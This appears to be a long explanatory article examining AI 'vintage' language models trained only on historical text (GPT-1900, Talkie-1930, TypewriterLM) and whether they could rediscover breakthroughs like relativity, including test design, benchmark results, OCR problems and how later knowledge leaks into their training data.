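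The system runs until it reports success, persists with a wrong answer, or reports that it can't solve the problem. Benrimoh and colleagues considered the last option essential because a machine might otherwise never stop.

Neither paper specifies how many attempts a system gets, which matters because language models usually give different answers on different runs. A system that finds relativity in 1 of every 1,000 attempts on average would have about a 63% chance of finding it at least once in 1,000 attempts (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Whether this counts as a pass depends on whether the system can pick out the right answer from its other answers, and the procedure doesn't cover that.

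Finally, the testers verify the answer formally and compare it with the historical breakthrough. To pass, the answer must be formally equivalent to the breakthrough or supersede it. The preprint restricts the test to physics and mathematics for now, because equivalence is easier to prove there than in biology or art.

Even in physics, a formal comparison isn't always enough. Suppose the system submits Lorentz's theory with Poincaré's corrections. Its equations make the same predictions as Einstein's, so the comparison would suggest a pass. But the system would have kept the ether, and it could have copied the equations from its dataset. Most physicists would say it had missed the discovery. To fail it, the judges would need a written requirement about concepts, such as recognizing that two observers in relative motion can disagree about whether two events happened at the same time. That would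 be harder to check than an equation.

### What the authors leave open

Benrimoh and colleagues say they deliberately give no exact technical specifications, because historians of science, AI experts and leading figures in each field should agree on them. The 2026 article leaves open the limits on time and resources, the choice of experts, how to curate the dataset and how to decide whether a system has succeeded. They also don't specify how many breakthroughs, or what kinds, a system must reproduce to pass the test as a whole.

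The preprint also says that resources should scale with the target, and that reasonable limits "might be a controversial matter". It calls one success remarkable and five or ten extraordinary, but sets no pass mark. It recommends a committee that covers the relevant science, its history and AI. It also discusses partial credit, such as a score for how close the system comes to predicting an orbit or the mass of a particle, but says closeness is likely to be hard to measure in general.

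Despite all this, the 2026 article describes the test as "a clear, falsifiable criterion", since a system either reproduces the breakthrough or it doesn't. The authors contrast this with the ambiguity of two benchmarks, ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) and Humanity's Last Exam (very difficult questions). The comparison is odd because both benchmarks have answer keys, but perhaps the authors mean that a high score on those tests is hard to interpret, which is fair.

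For now the criterion leaves much to the judges' discretion. The same submission, Lorentz's theory with corrections, passes or fails depending on how they interpret "formally equivalent". The result also depends on the number of attempts allowed, since a weak system can fail with one and pass with a thousand. If the committee decides these questions after reading the answers, a disappointed developer or a sceptic could reasonably complain that it changed the rules.

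The preprint contains most of a remedy, which the shorter article leaves out. It would ask scientists who propose a target to specify a dataset with a justified date, a set of unsolved problems, limits on time and computing, and a benchmark for success. If the committee fixed those four things before the system started, along with the number of attempts and the names of the judges, the result would be much harder to dispute. The committee couldn't publish these details in advance, because the target has to stay secret from the developers, but it could deposit them with a third party and publish them afterwards.

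## Machina Mirabilis: a model of pre-1900 text asked about relativity and quanta

Neither Evans's description of vintage models nor the Einstein Test protocol reported a trial. In early 2026 the independent researcher Michael Hla tried a small version of the experiment. He trained a language model, GPT-1900, from scratch on English text from before 1900, gave it the evidence behind four discoveries in physics, and examined how it interpreted that evidence. He called the project Machina Mirabilis, a play on *annus mirabilis*, the "year of wonders" 1905 in which Einstein published special relativity and his theory of light quanta.

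The model wrote a few sentences that resemble the right answers. Unfortunately, several things other than reasoning could explain them.

### How Hla built the model

The pretraining text was about 22 billion tokens from digitised books and American newspapers. Old newspapers scan badly. For example, an 1868 New-York Tribune article in the collection has "Pnbhc opinion" instead of "Public opinion".

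To keep later physics out, Hla removed any document that named Einstein, contained a word such as "photon", "spacetime" or "transistor", or mentioned five or more years after 1900. Documents were also removed if at least three ambiguous words, such as "quantum", "nuclear" and "radiation", appeared together. The thresholds are a compromise, since a nineteenth-century lawyer could write "quantum" to mean an amount of money. A two-page modern preface to a long old book can still pass if it avoids the forbidden words and mentions only a few dates.

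GPT-1900 has 3.29 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as Talkie. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) independently tested it alongside their own vintage model, TypewriterLM, and two models trained on modern text. They used ARC, a set of school science questions in an easy and a hard version, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score about 25%.

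| Model | Parameters | Text up to | ARC, easy | ARC, hard | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 36.7 | 23.9 | 32.3 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.55 billion | 2019 | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 |

GPT-1900 is a very weak model to ask for quantum theory. It does no better than guessing on the harder school questions, and it scores below GPT-2 XL, a model trained on modern text that is half its size and was already old in 2026. Part of the gap comes from unfamiliar language. When Luo and colleagues rewrote some of the HellaSwag questions as old-fashioned prose about old-fashioned subjects, GPT-1900's score rose to 36.0 while the modern models' scores fell.

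Hla then continued the training on about 290 million tokens of old physics writing, roughly 1.3% of the amount in the first stage. Next he did instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to answer questions, using about 53,000 pairs of instructions and responses that he produced with a modern model's help. The physics versions start from a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model) that Hla tuned on a smaller set of 32,489 conversations without strong opinions or political positions, according to his model card for *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*.

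The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Claude Sonnet 4, a modern model made by Anthropic, did the scoring. Hla used a method called REINFORCE, which in its usual form changes the parameters after each answer by an amount proportional to

(score − typical score) × ∇ log P(answer)

The second factor is the direction in parameter space that makes that answer more probable. Training makes an answer more likely if its score is above the typical one and less likely if it is below. The judge can therefore influence what the model writes without writing any physics itself.

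### Where modern text comes in

GPT-1900's training is designed to be free of modern influence until the instruction pairs. Luo and colleagues point out that GPT-1900 learned to answer from responses that a modern model wrote freely, whereas they restricted TypewriterLM's responses almost entirely to words from the old document behind each one. Their reason is that modern habits of phrasing and thought can survive in a text even after every modern fact is removed.

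Hla, who publishes his models on Hugging Face as mhla, writes in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* that the standard 22-billion-token base model "includes some post-1900 data". According to the card for the tuned model, the physics texts in the second stage were "pre-1905" rather than pre-1900.

The five years matter because Max Planck presented the first quantum hypothesis in December 1900, Philipp Lenard published the main measurements of the photoelectric effect in 1902, and Lorentz published nearly all the equations of special relativity, in English, in 1904. Hla also trained a model with a later cutoff, *GPT-1905*, and wrote on its card that it "knows of Planck's early work and Lorentz's electron theory". Physics books from before 1905 could have taught GPT-1900 about Planck too. The cards do not establish that its physics set included Planck's hypothesis, but a 1905 cutoff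 would not exclude it.

Hla evidently saw the problem, because he built a second chain of models from a base trained only on pre-1900 text, with five training passes over a matching set of physics books. But the best-scoring physics model identified in his cards, version 11 of what he calls "contradiction" training, comes from the original chain.

### The four targets

Hla asked about blackbody radiation, the photoelectric effect, special relativity and general relativity.

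A blackbody is an idealised object that absorbs all the light falling on it, so that its own glow depends only on its temperature. Classical physics gives every possible vibration of the light inside a hot cavity the same average energy, kT, where T is the temperature and k is a constant. There is no highest frequency, so the total comes out infinite. Planck supposed that matter exchanges energy with light only in units of hν, where ν is the frequency and h is a new constant. The average energy of a vibration then becomes

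hν / (e^(hν/kT) − 1)

At low frequencies this average energy is close to kT. When hν is ten times kT, it is only about 1/2,200 of kT, because a single unit of energy is far larger than heat usually supplies. High frequencies therefore contribute very little, and the total is finite.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, describe Planck's step as abduction, the invention of a new hypothesis to explain a surprising fact. They say that neither the data nor the existing rules could have supplied the idea of energy units, and that Planck adopted it because an infinite prediction was physically unacceptable. Textbooks usually tell it this way, but events happened in a different order. In 1900 Planck was defending a formula by Wilhelm Wien that predicts no infinity. That autumn, measurements in Berlin showed that it failed at long wavelengths. Planck found a formula that fitted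 the new data and only then looked for a derivation, which needed the energy units. The infinity became a famous problem some years later, and the physicist Paul Ehrenfest named it the "ultraviolet catastrophe" in 1911.

A prompt that presents the infinite energy as a contradiction therefore gives the model a much stronger reason to abandon classical physics than Planck had. A prompt closer to his situation would contain a table of measurements and a formula that nearly fits them. Balani and Panda's account of what came next is better supported. In it, Planck borrowed a way of counting arrangements from Ludwig Boltzmann, whose approach he had distrusted, and at first treated the energy units as a formal device.

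In the photoelectric effect, light knocks electrons out of a metal. The other two targets are Einstein's theories of relativity. For the general theory, Hla supplied the elevator thought experiment, which already contains one of the theory's main ideas.

### What the photoelectric prompt gives away

The photoelectric prompt contains the observations, the classical assumptions, and a question about which assumption fails. Each part spares the model some of the work Einstein had to do.

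*The observations.* Two facts make the effect a puzzle. Below a certain frequency, which depends on the metal, no electrons come out however bright the light is. Above it, brighter light releases more electrons but not faster ones. If light were only a wave, a brighter wave should shake the electrons harder. Einstein's explanation was that light of frequency ν arrives in units of hν and that one electron absorbs one unit, so the fastest electrons leave with energy

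K = hν − φ

where φ is the energy it takes to get out of the metal. For zinc, φ is about 4.3 electronvolts. A unit of violet light carries about 3.1, so no amount of visible light will do.

Most of this could not appear in pre-1900 text. Heinrich Hertz noticed the effect in 1887, but Lenard found only in 1902 that brightness does not change the electrons' speed, and Robert Millikan confirmed the straight-line relation between K and ν only in the 1910s. It is fair to give the model Lenard's result, since Einstein had it too, but not to present the relation with frequency as an established fact, because in 1905 it was Einstein's prediction.

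Einstein also didn't start from the photoelectric effect. His paper opens by contrasting the theory of matter, which is made of separate particles, with the theory of light as a continuous wave. It then shows that classical physics gives the light in a hot cavity infinite energy. The central argument, which comes after that, concerns the entropy of light, a measure of how many ways its energy can be arranged. He showed that if light of high frequency ν and total energy E expands from volume V₀ to V, its entropy changes by

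k (E/hν) ln(V/V₀)

For a gas of n separate particles, the change in entropy is k n ln(V/V₀). The light's change matches this if the light consists of n = E/hν separate pieces. The photoelectric effect came near the end of the paper, as one of several things the idea would explain. A prompt that opens with this effect follows the order of a modern textbook, whose author has already picked it out as the important clue.

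The list of classical physics' assumptions is probably the most helpful part of the prompt. People rarely write down their own assumptions, and a good part of Einstein's achievement was to notice one. The list also affects which rival explanations a model can choose. Lenard kept the wave theory but abandoned the assumption that an electron gets its energy from the light. He proposed that light only triggers the release of electrons, whose energy comes from inside the atom. This explains why brighter light doesn't give the electrons more energy, and physicists took it seriously for years. A list that omits this assumption leaves out the best explanation of 1902, and even if the list includes it, a judge who knows the modern answer may mark a model down for rejecting it.

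Asking which assumption fails reveals that one of them does. Physicists at the time also had to consider that the measurements were wrong, that the calculation was wrong, or that some extra mechanism would reconcile the theory with the measurements. The question turns an open problem into one close to multiple choice, and a model that picked one of the four listed assumptions at random would be right a quarter of the time.

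GPT-1900 received the relevant facts, the relevant assumptions and the news that they conflict, much as BACON received the two columns of data that mattered. It still had to choose which assumption to reject and say what should replace it. The replacement is easier than it sounds, because classical physics assumes that light delivers its energy continuously, and denying that more or less amounts to saying that light comes in separate pieces. Linking the energy of each piece to the light's frequency, E = hν, is harder, and a model has to make that link to explain why dim violet light can eject electrons from a metal when bright red light can't.

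### What the model answered

The model's most striking answer about light was that light consists of "disconnected parts". Its answer about gravity was that gravity pulls on the medium that carries light.

In other answers, the model picked an assumption unrelated to the observations and followed it to the end. The form of the prompt makes this mistake easy.

Hla also examined the probabilities behind the answers. For a sentence that could end in a classical word or in the word that the discovery calls for, the log-odds are

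ln [ P(classical word) / P(new word) ]

A positive value means that the model leans towards classical physics. For example, if it gave "continuous" a probability of 0.6 and "discrete" 0.2, the log-odds would be ln 3, or about 1.1. The model could write that light comes in pieces, but when it had to choose between the words directly, the log-odds favoured the classical ones.

This makes sense if the unusual answers are a minority that turns up when someone draws enough samples. A language model picks each token at random, weighted by probability, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely ones. According to the model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, an earlier physics version, users "may need to play with temperature to get good results".

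### Reasoning, or something easier

The model may have reasoned from the observations to the conclusion, at least roughly. Its reasoning could be real even if it was unreliable, and a person can have a good hunch while still mostly believing the old theory. The derailed answers weigh against this explanation, but not decisively.

The answer could also have come from memory. Newton argued that light consists of small bodies, and the nineteenth-century books in the model's training text discuss his theory at length, mostly to explain why the wave theory had replaced it. If a prompt says that the wave picture is in trouble, Newton's theory is the obvious alternative in that text. "Disconnected parts" fits Newton's theory about as well as Einstein's. An answer that tied the energy of each part to the frequency of the light would be much harder to explain as memory, at least from a model trained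 on no text about Planck.

The gravity answer also has old sources. Newton asked in his *Opticks* whether bodies act on light at a distance and bend its rays, and in 1804 the astronomer Johann Georg von Soldner published a calculation of how far the Sun would bend a passing ray. In Einstein's argument, a beam of light crossing an elevator that accelerates upwards seems to curve down, because the floor rises while the light is on its way. If gravity and acceleration are equivalent, light must curve under gravity too. GPT-1900's answer describes a similar effect, but it keeps the ether and treats gravity as a pull, as Newton did. I would be reluctant to call that progress towards general relativity.

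The model may have learned the answer from its judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which has learned modern physics. If one in a hundred of the model's early answers said that light comes in pieces, and the judge gave those answers higher marks, training would make them more common, whether or not the model had any reason to prefer them. The card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes training the model to reason about evidence that contradicts nineteenth-century physics, with the photoelectric effect, blackbody radiation and radioactive decay as examples. Two of those three are also among Hla's four targets. The card lists the evaluation problems but not the training problems, so it doesn't show how much they overlapped. Even without any overlap, rewarding a model for explaining why classical physics fails will train it to say that classical physics is wrong.

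Some indirect evidence suggests that modern training data can improve how a modern judge rates a model's answers. Luo and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini compare GPT-1900's replies to everyday requests with those of two versions of TypewriterLM. GPT-1900 won 53.5% of the comparisons against one version and 58% against the other, although it is less than half TypewriterLM's size and did worse on all three benchmarks in the table. GPT-1900 had learned to answer from a modern model's prose, and another modern model might well rate that kind of prose more highly. The two models differ in other ways too, so this evidence is only suggestive.

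Finally, someone chose which answers to show. *GPT-1900 Drafts*, by mhla, lists fifteen intermediate models with reinforcement learning in their names, all from about a month of work in February and March 2026, in addition to versions 6 and 11 of the contradiction training. Trying many versions is fine, but the best answer from the best version is weak evidence of what the model usually does.

Version 6's card reports a physics score of 0.58 at training step 385, where the evaluation score peaked. Picking the peak tends to exaggerate a model's performance. If ten checkpoints all had a true score of 0.50, and each measurement had a random error of about 0.05, the best of the ten would score about 0.58 on average. Hla's evaluation may have been less noisy, but a fresh set of problems would be a better check.

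Some simple experiments could separate these explanations. Running the same prompts on the model from before reinforcement learning would show how much the judge contributed. Changing the evidence in the prompt would reveal even more. A tester could write a photoelectric prompt in which brighter light does release faster electrons, as the wave theory predicts, and see whether the model still answers "disconnected parts". If it did, the observations would not have led it to that answer. Counting how many answers in a hundred reach the idea under each condition would be more informative than any single good sentence.

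Balani and Panda raise a more general version of the worry, drawing on the philosopher Luciano Floridi and his colleagues. A model can assemble a plausible hypothesis from explanations people have already written, so a good hypothesis alone doesn't show that the model inferred it. A date cutoff weakens this objection by removing the finished explanation, but it leaves in Newton's corpuscles and other half-developed ideas that the discoverers could draw on themselves.

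### Hla's verdict and the foreword

Hla did not claim that his model had rediscovered anything. He thought it was too small to reason meaningfully, though he saw glimpses of intuition in its better answers. His assessment seems about right, if a little generous about the intuition, because the prompts already contained much of the solution.

A translator's foreword that names relativity also got past the filters, and this was discovered late. Rules based on counting can miss such a text. One foreword among 22 billion tokens can't have taught the model much physics, though it would matter more if it was among the 290 million tokens of physics. Either way, the filter let through the subject Hla most wanted to exclude.

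The independent tests suggest that leakage of this kind was small. Luo and colleagues asked the tuned GPT-1900 about 1,246 historical events from after its cutoff, and its answers showed some knowledge of only two or three. But it also did badly on 498 events from before the cutoff, giving the right year and a further correct detail for 5.6%, and some correct detail for 13.5%. A model that recalls so little could have been trained on text about many later events without showing it, so the test can rule out heavy leakage but not a few stray pages. The questions also came from Wikipedia's timelines of world events, so they were unlikely to reveal whether the training text included anything about Planck.

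Luo and colleagues did not repeat the physics questions, but they name the Einstein test as a use for vintage models that needs leakage-free training. They also found leaks in their own model. Anyone rerunning Hla's experiment has a better starting point than he did, because models trained only on pre-1900 text now exist. Putting the same four prompts to those models and to GPT-1905 would show whether five extra years of physics improve the answers.

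## Talkie-1930: how capable a model of old text can be

A larger vintage model might do better than GPT-1900. Talkie is the largest its developers know of, according to *Introducing talkie*. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto and Alec Radford, who worked on OpenAI's early GPT models, released it in April 2026.

Talkie-1930's training data stops at the end of 1930 because works published by then are out of copyright in the United States. Its 260 billion tokens come from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The developers used only English text so that they could check it themselves. Patents should help with questions about inventions, because they explain in detail how devices work.

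Anyone can reuse the models under the Apache 2.0 licence, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in a blog post on *Introducing talkie*. But talkie's Hugging Face page listed no public datasets at the end of May 2026, so outsiders could query Talkie but not search its training text.

### The modern twin

The developers also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture, number of parameters (13 billion) and amount of computation, but on text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages.

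Talkie and its twin differ only in their training text, so comparing them makes it easier to tell how much of Talkie's weakness comes from old text. Qwen3-4B easily beat Talkie on the school science questions that Luo and colleagues used, but it also differs from Talkie in size, design and amount of training text.

Talkie scores lower than the twin on average. The two are similar on core language understanding and numeracy, but Talkie falls behind on tests of knowledge. It has no way of knowing the answers to some of those questions because they concern things from after 1930. When the developers removed these questions, the gap roughly halved.

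They suspect the rest comes from badly transcribed text and a different mix of subjects. Contamination may also have raised the twin's scores. Modern wording is another possible cause, and the old-fashioned version of HellaSwag that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for Luo and colleagues gives a rough idea of its effect. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Parameters | ARC, easy | ARC, hard | HellaSwag | HellaSwag in old prose |
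|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 13 billion | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 | 52.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.55 billion | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 | 54.0 |

When a modern model rewrites the common-sense questions to imitate old prose, Qwen3-4B's lead over Talkie shrinks from 16 points to less than two, which is small enough to be chance. But imitation may differ from real old prose, and common sense about cooking and fishing is very different from physics. Nobody has rewritten the ARC science questions in the same way, so it is unclear how much of the gap on those would remain.

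The talkie collection on Hugging Face offers the twin for controlled comparisons, which could include a discovery test. Suppose an experimenter asks both models about an idea from 1936. The twin's training text probably includes pages about it, so if the twin can't explain it clearly, a model of this size is too weak for the question and Talkie's failure is no evidence about invention. If the twin explains it well and Talkie makes no progress, Talkie's failure is more informative.

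### How well Talkie answers questions about its own time

To discover something, a model first has to understand what people already knew. Luo and colleagues asked Talkie about 719 historical events from before its cutoff. After post-training, it gave the right year and a further correct detail for 34.5% of them, and some correct detail for 53.3%. Before post-training, the figures were 2.9% and 8.8%. Most of that difference probably comes from learning to answer questions at all, although post-training also included material from old encyclopedias. GPT-1900 did far worse than the post-trained Talkie, but on its own, smaller set of past events.

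Talkie looks weaker on *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models represent the past. When models had to write their own answers, recent reasoning models scored above 90% on knowledge questions and on filling gaps in passages. Talkie did not do well on these tasks, and its post-trained version struggled even with the gap-filling. It did better at writing passages that might have appeared in a given historical context, where it beat the other open-weight models (those anyone can download) and OpenAI's GPT-4o. No model scored above 71.7% on that task.

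A modern model trained on the whole web can answer questions about the past better than a model trained only on old text. Talkie's advantage in a discovery test is that it knows less about what came later. Its predictions are erratic. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* reports that one user got it to predict another world war in 1936, but that it also predicted the sun would have stopped shining by 1999.

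### Scanned pages

All of Talkie's training text started out on paper, so computers had to convert scanned pages into characters, a process called optical character recognition (OCR). Conventional OCR programs make many mistakes on old books. In the developers' sample from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "lovely emerald green" came out as "l^^ely e^merald ^reen".

The developers measured the damage by training models on different transcriptions of the same pre-1931 texts, using the same amount of computation, and averaging the results over 63 tests. A model trained on conventional OCR text reached 30% of the learning efficiency of one trained on human transcriptions, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to 68%. They don't define learning efficiency precisely, but it is unlikely to be a plain ratio of test scores, because random guessing gets a quarter of the answers right on a four-choice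 test.

Such errors make a model waste some of its training on junk text that nobody could predict, and leave it with fewer clean examples of the words the junk replaced.

More accurate OCR uses modern vision-language models, which process both images and text. The developers found that these models insert modern facts into the transcriptions, which would defeat the purpose of a cutoff. They are instead building their own OCR system from old material and plan to transcribe the whole collection again with it. This could improve the next model considerably, even with no new books.

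OCR errors may have hurt physics more than the 63-test average can show. Conventional OCR struggles with anything but simple layouts, including equations with fractions, Greek letters and superscripts. A model can have all the right physics journals in its training text and still have learned from few intact formulas.

### Writing Python after 100 tries

The developers came closest to testing invention when they tested computer programming. Talkie's training text predates digital computers, and Python, the language they chose, dates from 1991. They ran HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises, on pairs of vintage and modern models of several sizes. Each prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples. They gave each model 100 attempts at every exercise and counted the exercise as solved if at least one attempt worked.

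The vintage models did far worse than the web-trained ones, though they improved slowly and steadily with size. Every correct program the vintage models wrote was either a single simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples.

The best of these solutions decodes a cipher. The prompt gave Talkie a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and asked for the function that decodes it. With letters numbered from 0 to 25, the encoding rule is

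new letter = (old letter + 5) mod 26

where "mod 26" means the remainder after dividing by 26, so that the count wraps round from z to a. Talkie copied the program and changed +5 to −5, which is right. The developers say this suggests an understanding of inverse functions.

Talkie may have understood the change it made, but a much simpler process could produce the same result. The line of code it copied contains three plus or minus signs, because it also has to convert between letters and the computer's numbering of characters. A program that copied the line and flipped one of the three signs at random would be right a third of the time, and would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 attempts. Telling these explanations apart would require seeing the other attempts. If most of them changed the same sign, understanding is the better explanation.

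Talkie's success also involved a little luck. Moving the letter a (number 0) back five places gives −5, which Python's remainder operation turns into 21, the number for v. In some other languages the remainder would stay at −5 and the same program would fail. Talkie could not have learned which rule Python follows unless one of the examples happened to show it.

The test shows that a model can learn a little of an unfamiliar notation from a few examples. It shows less about invention, because the prompt supplied the task and almost all of the solution, and an automatic check picked out the one attempt that worked.

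A later experiment gave Talkie much more help. In *talkie-1930-coder*, ricdomolm reports training it further on 100,000 recorded sessions of software repair, then testing it on 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in published software. Talkie fixed 4.48% of them on average over five runs, and the twin fixed 5.75% after the same extra training. The difference is about six tasks, and Talkie's total ranged from 16 to 23 across its runs.

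Both scores are low, and the model's size may be limiting them. But the code in the twin's web pages seems to have given it little advantage once both models had the same further training. This result is slightly worrying for discovery tests, because it suggests how much modern skill a vintage model can acquire after pretraining.

### The inventions its developers named

*Introducing talkie* gives three documents from after the cutoff as examples of what a vintage model might be asked to come up with on its own: Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper *On Computable Numbers* and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent for xerography, the process used in photocopiers. The developers report no attempt at any of them, and nobody else seems to have published one.

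A test using the helicopter would need to define it narrowly, because Étienne Oehmichen had already flown one round a one-kilometre circuit in 1924. The target would have to be Sikorsky's layout, in which a small tail rotor stops the body from spinning. Sikorsky applied for his patent in June 1931, only six months after Talkie's cutoff.

Turing's paper introduced an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape and can carry out any calculation that follows fixed rules. He was answering a question David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann posed in a 1928 German textbook. The training text of an English-only model may include little or nothing about that question, so the experimenter would have to supply it.

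Xerography may be the best rediscovery test for Talkie because it combines effects that scientists had known for decades. Selenium conducts electricity better in light, and powder clings to the charged parts of a surface. Carlson's process charges a plate and projects an image onto it. The light drains the charge from the bright areas, and powder sticks to the areas that are still charged. English books from before 1931 describe both effects, so a model would need to connect them and find a use for the result.

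The nearest thing to a trial used a different discovery. Sloan (2026), in *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, asked Talkie about Claude Shannon's master's thesis, written at MIT in the late 1930s, which showed that George Boole's algebra of logic also describes electrical switches. Current flows through two switches in a row only if both are closed, just as "A and B" is true only if both are true. Two switches side by side behave like "A or B", because current flows if either is closed. The idea was within reach much earlier, because the physicist Paul Ehrenfest had suggested applying the algebra to telephone exchanges in a Russian book review in 1910.

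Sloan asked whether there might be any correspondence between electric circuits and Boole's logic. Talkie answered "I think not" and added that the propositions of logic are independent of electrical considerations. The question named both of the things Shannon connected, so the model failed despite a very strong hint. But a single answer to a yes-or-no question proves little either way. Sloan called the test unfair because Talkie has not been trained to work through a problem at length by trying an idea, doubting it and coming back to it.

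He also wondered whether general relativity is too hard a target. He thought a language model was more likely to have insights like Shannon's, which connect two known things. Even those didn't seem especially likely to him yet, since Shannon's idea came from working with real, tangled circuits as well as from reading.

### How much old text is left

The developers estimate that the trillion or more tokens they hope to collect would be enough to train a model at the level of GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT in 2022. As a step towards this, they were training a model at the level of GPT-3, from 2020, and hoped to release it in summer 2026. They do not seem to have done so. In mid-September their page still gave "this summer" as the hoped-for release date, and *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), from the same month, still counts the 13-billion-parameter Talkie among the largest models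 of its kind.

The estimate is plausible for the quantity of text. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, not many more than Talkie's 260 billion. Talkie has 20 training tokens per parameter, a ratio commonly used as a rule of thumb for using computation efficiently. At that ratio, a trillion tokens would support a model of about 50 billion parameters. The estimate looks more optimistic for the quality of the text, because most of GPT-3.5's text was digital from the start and included a lot of computer code.

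A model for testing general relativity would have less text to train on, because Hassabis's cutoff is 1911. Luo and colleagues gathered 54 billion tokens up to 1913 for TypewriterLM, and Hla had 22 billion up to 1900. The teams used different sources, so the totals don't measure exactly how the supply of text grows with the date, but publishing did expand, and the 1920s added a great deal. Developers can train on the same text several times, as Luo and colleagues did about two and a half times, but each pass helps less than the one before.

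Luo and colleagues call historical text "finite and non-renewable", and Sloan suspected that Talkie's developers had already searched thoroughly for it. Some of it is still uncollected or badly transcribed. *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (2026) describes extracting billions of high-quality tokens from old newspapers, which would help, although Talkie already has hundreds of billions.

Other languages are probably a better source for physics. Einstein published his early papers on gravity in German, and so did many of the people he argued with. Talkie's developers call expansion to more languages a high priority. Smaller languages add less text. For example, *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a collection of 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918.

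Two other projects show the range of existing models. Economic historians in Zurich and Cologne developed Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models trained on 80 billion tokens of text, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. An experimenter could put the same question to models with cutoffs before and after a discovery, such as Turing's in 1936, and see what difference the extra years make. TimeCapsuleLLM has about 1.2 billion parameters and was trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875. It scored at about the level of guessing on all three benchmarks that Luo and colleagues used, and it produces phrases such as "Digitized by Google", left over from the scans.

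Even if the developers reach GPT-3.5's level, they will be years behind the frontier. In November 2026, TechRadar's *ChatGPT-6.2 makes 'significant historical discovery' in only 22 minutes* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had identified the artist of an anonymous sketchbook from 1808. The model searched public sources on the web, which the original ChatGPT couldn't do, and proposed a French aristocrat who had served in Canada as a British officer. It also pointed to a microfilmed diary that could confirm this, and the handwriting in the diary matched. Mark Humphries, the historian who set the task, had included a couple of suggestions that turned out to be false leads.

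Hassabis's verdict on the systems of February 2026, which were far ahead of GPT-3.5, suggests that a vintage model at GPT-3.5's level would fail his test because it lacked general ability. More old text may not be the only way to improve such a model, because modern reasoning models also get much of their skill from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. A developer could try this with problems from before the cutoff, such as old university exam papers and textbook exercises with printed solutions.

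## How later knowledge gets into a historical model, and how it is measured

Talkie, GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM were all trained on text filtered by date, but some later text still got in. It came in through wrong dates, modern writing inside old books, and the modern software that developers use to prepare text and train models. Developers look for these leaks mainly by testing what a model knows about dated historical events. Those tests can find heavy leakage, but they are poor at finding a few pages about one idea, which may be enough to spoil a discovery test.

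### Wrong dates

Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's training text comes from books in Harvard's libraries, which Luo and colleagues filtered by the main date in each catalogue record. That date is the year of printing for an ordinary book, but it can be the year the series began for a journal or an annual report. *Mineral Resources of the United States* began in 1882, so a volume published after the First World War was dated 1882, and TypewriterLM could answer that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918. An earlier version had information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, apparently from a late volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which started in 1789.

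This mistake is especially serious for a physics test because scientific journals are also long-running series. A 1920s volume of a journal founded in 1850 could contain a full account of general relativity.

Classical Chinese texts are harder to date because the open collections don't record publication dates. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a model meant to learn only from text written before 1840. The first attempt dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. It assigned the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of 502–557, because his surname is written with the same character.

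Liu exposed the problem by giving the model the names of the Qing emperors' reigns in order, up to the reign that began in 1821, and checking which character it ranked as most likely to come next. The top-ranked character was the first in Xianfeng, the name of the reign that began in 1851. A model can't work out a future reign name by reasoning, so it must have learned this one from later text. After Liu rebuilt the collection, the character dropped to 203rd place.

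To rebuild it, Liu had a modern model sort 9,643 books by period from their titles, categories, lengths and opening characters, then deleted paragraphs that contained late reign names or modern scholars' names. Searching for the same names again would only have shown that the deletion worked, so Liu also searched for other signs of later writing. This search found at least four books that are probably too late, about 0.05% of the collection, as well as prefaces from 1914 and 1921.

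When Szymon Kocur assembled the Polish collection in *Wieszcz-XIX*, thirteen scans of modern editions got in, and the date field caught none of them. Removing every document that mentioned a later year would also have removed valid old text. An old encyclopedia seemed to mention 1989 because the scanning software had misread 1289, and a 1908 document about a loan listed repayments up to 1968.

### Later writing inside old books

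A file of a correctly dated work can include later text. One Chinese medical classic in Liu's collection still contains 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. Liu also mentions another developer's Chinese model, with a cutoff of 1424, whose author later found eighteenth-century editing in 19% of its documents. Similarly, the translator's foreword in a book by the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann got past Hla's filters.

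Translations are a less obvious source of later text. The library that supplied Kocur's cleanest texts files a translation under the period of the original work, so Polish translations of Proust from the late 1930s were classed as older text. Kocur found 90 documents that are certainly too late, or 0.04% of the collection. Counting everything by translators and authors who lived past 1918 raises the figure to 0.38%, which is an upper limit because many of them did the work before then. A physics collection would have the same problem with a 1950s English translation of an 1895 paper, because the translator would know which passages had turned out to matter.

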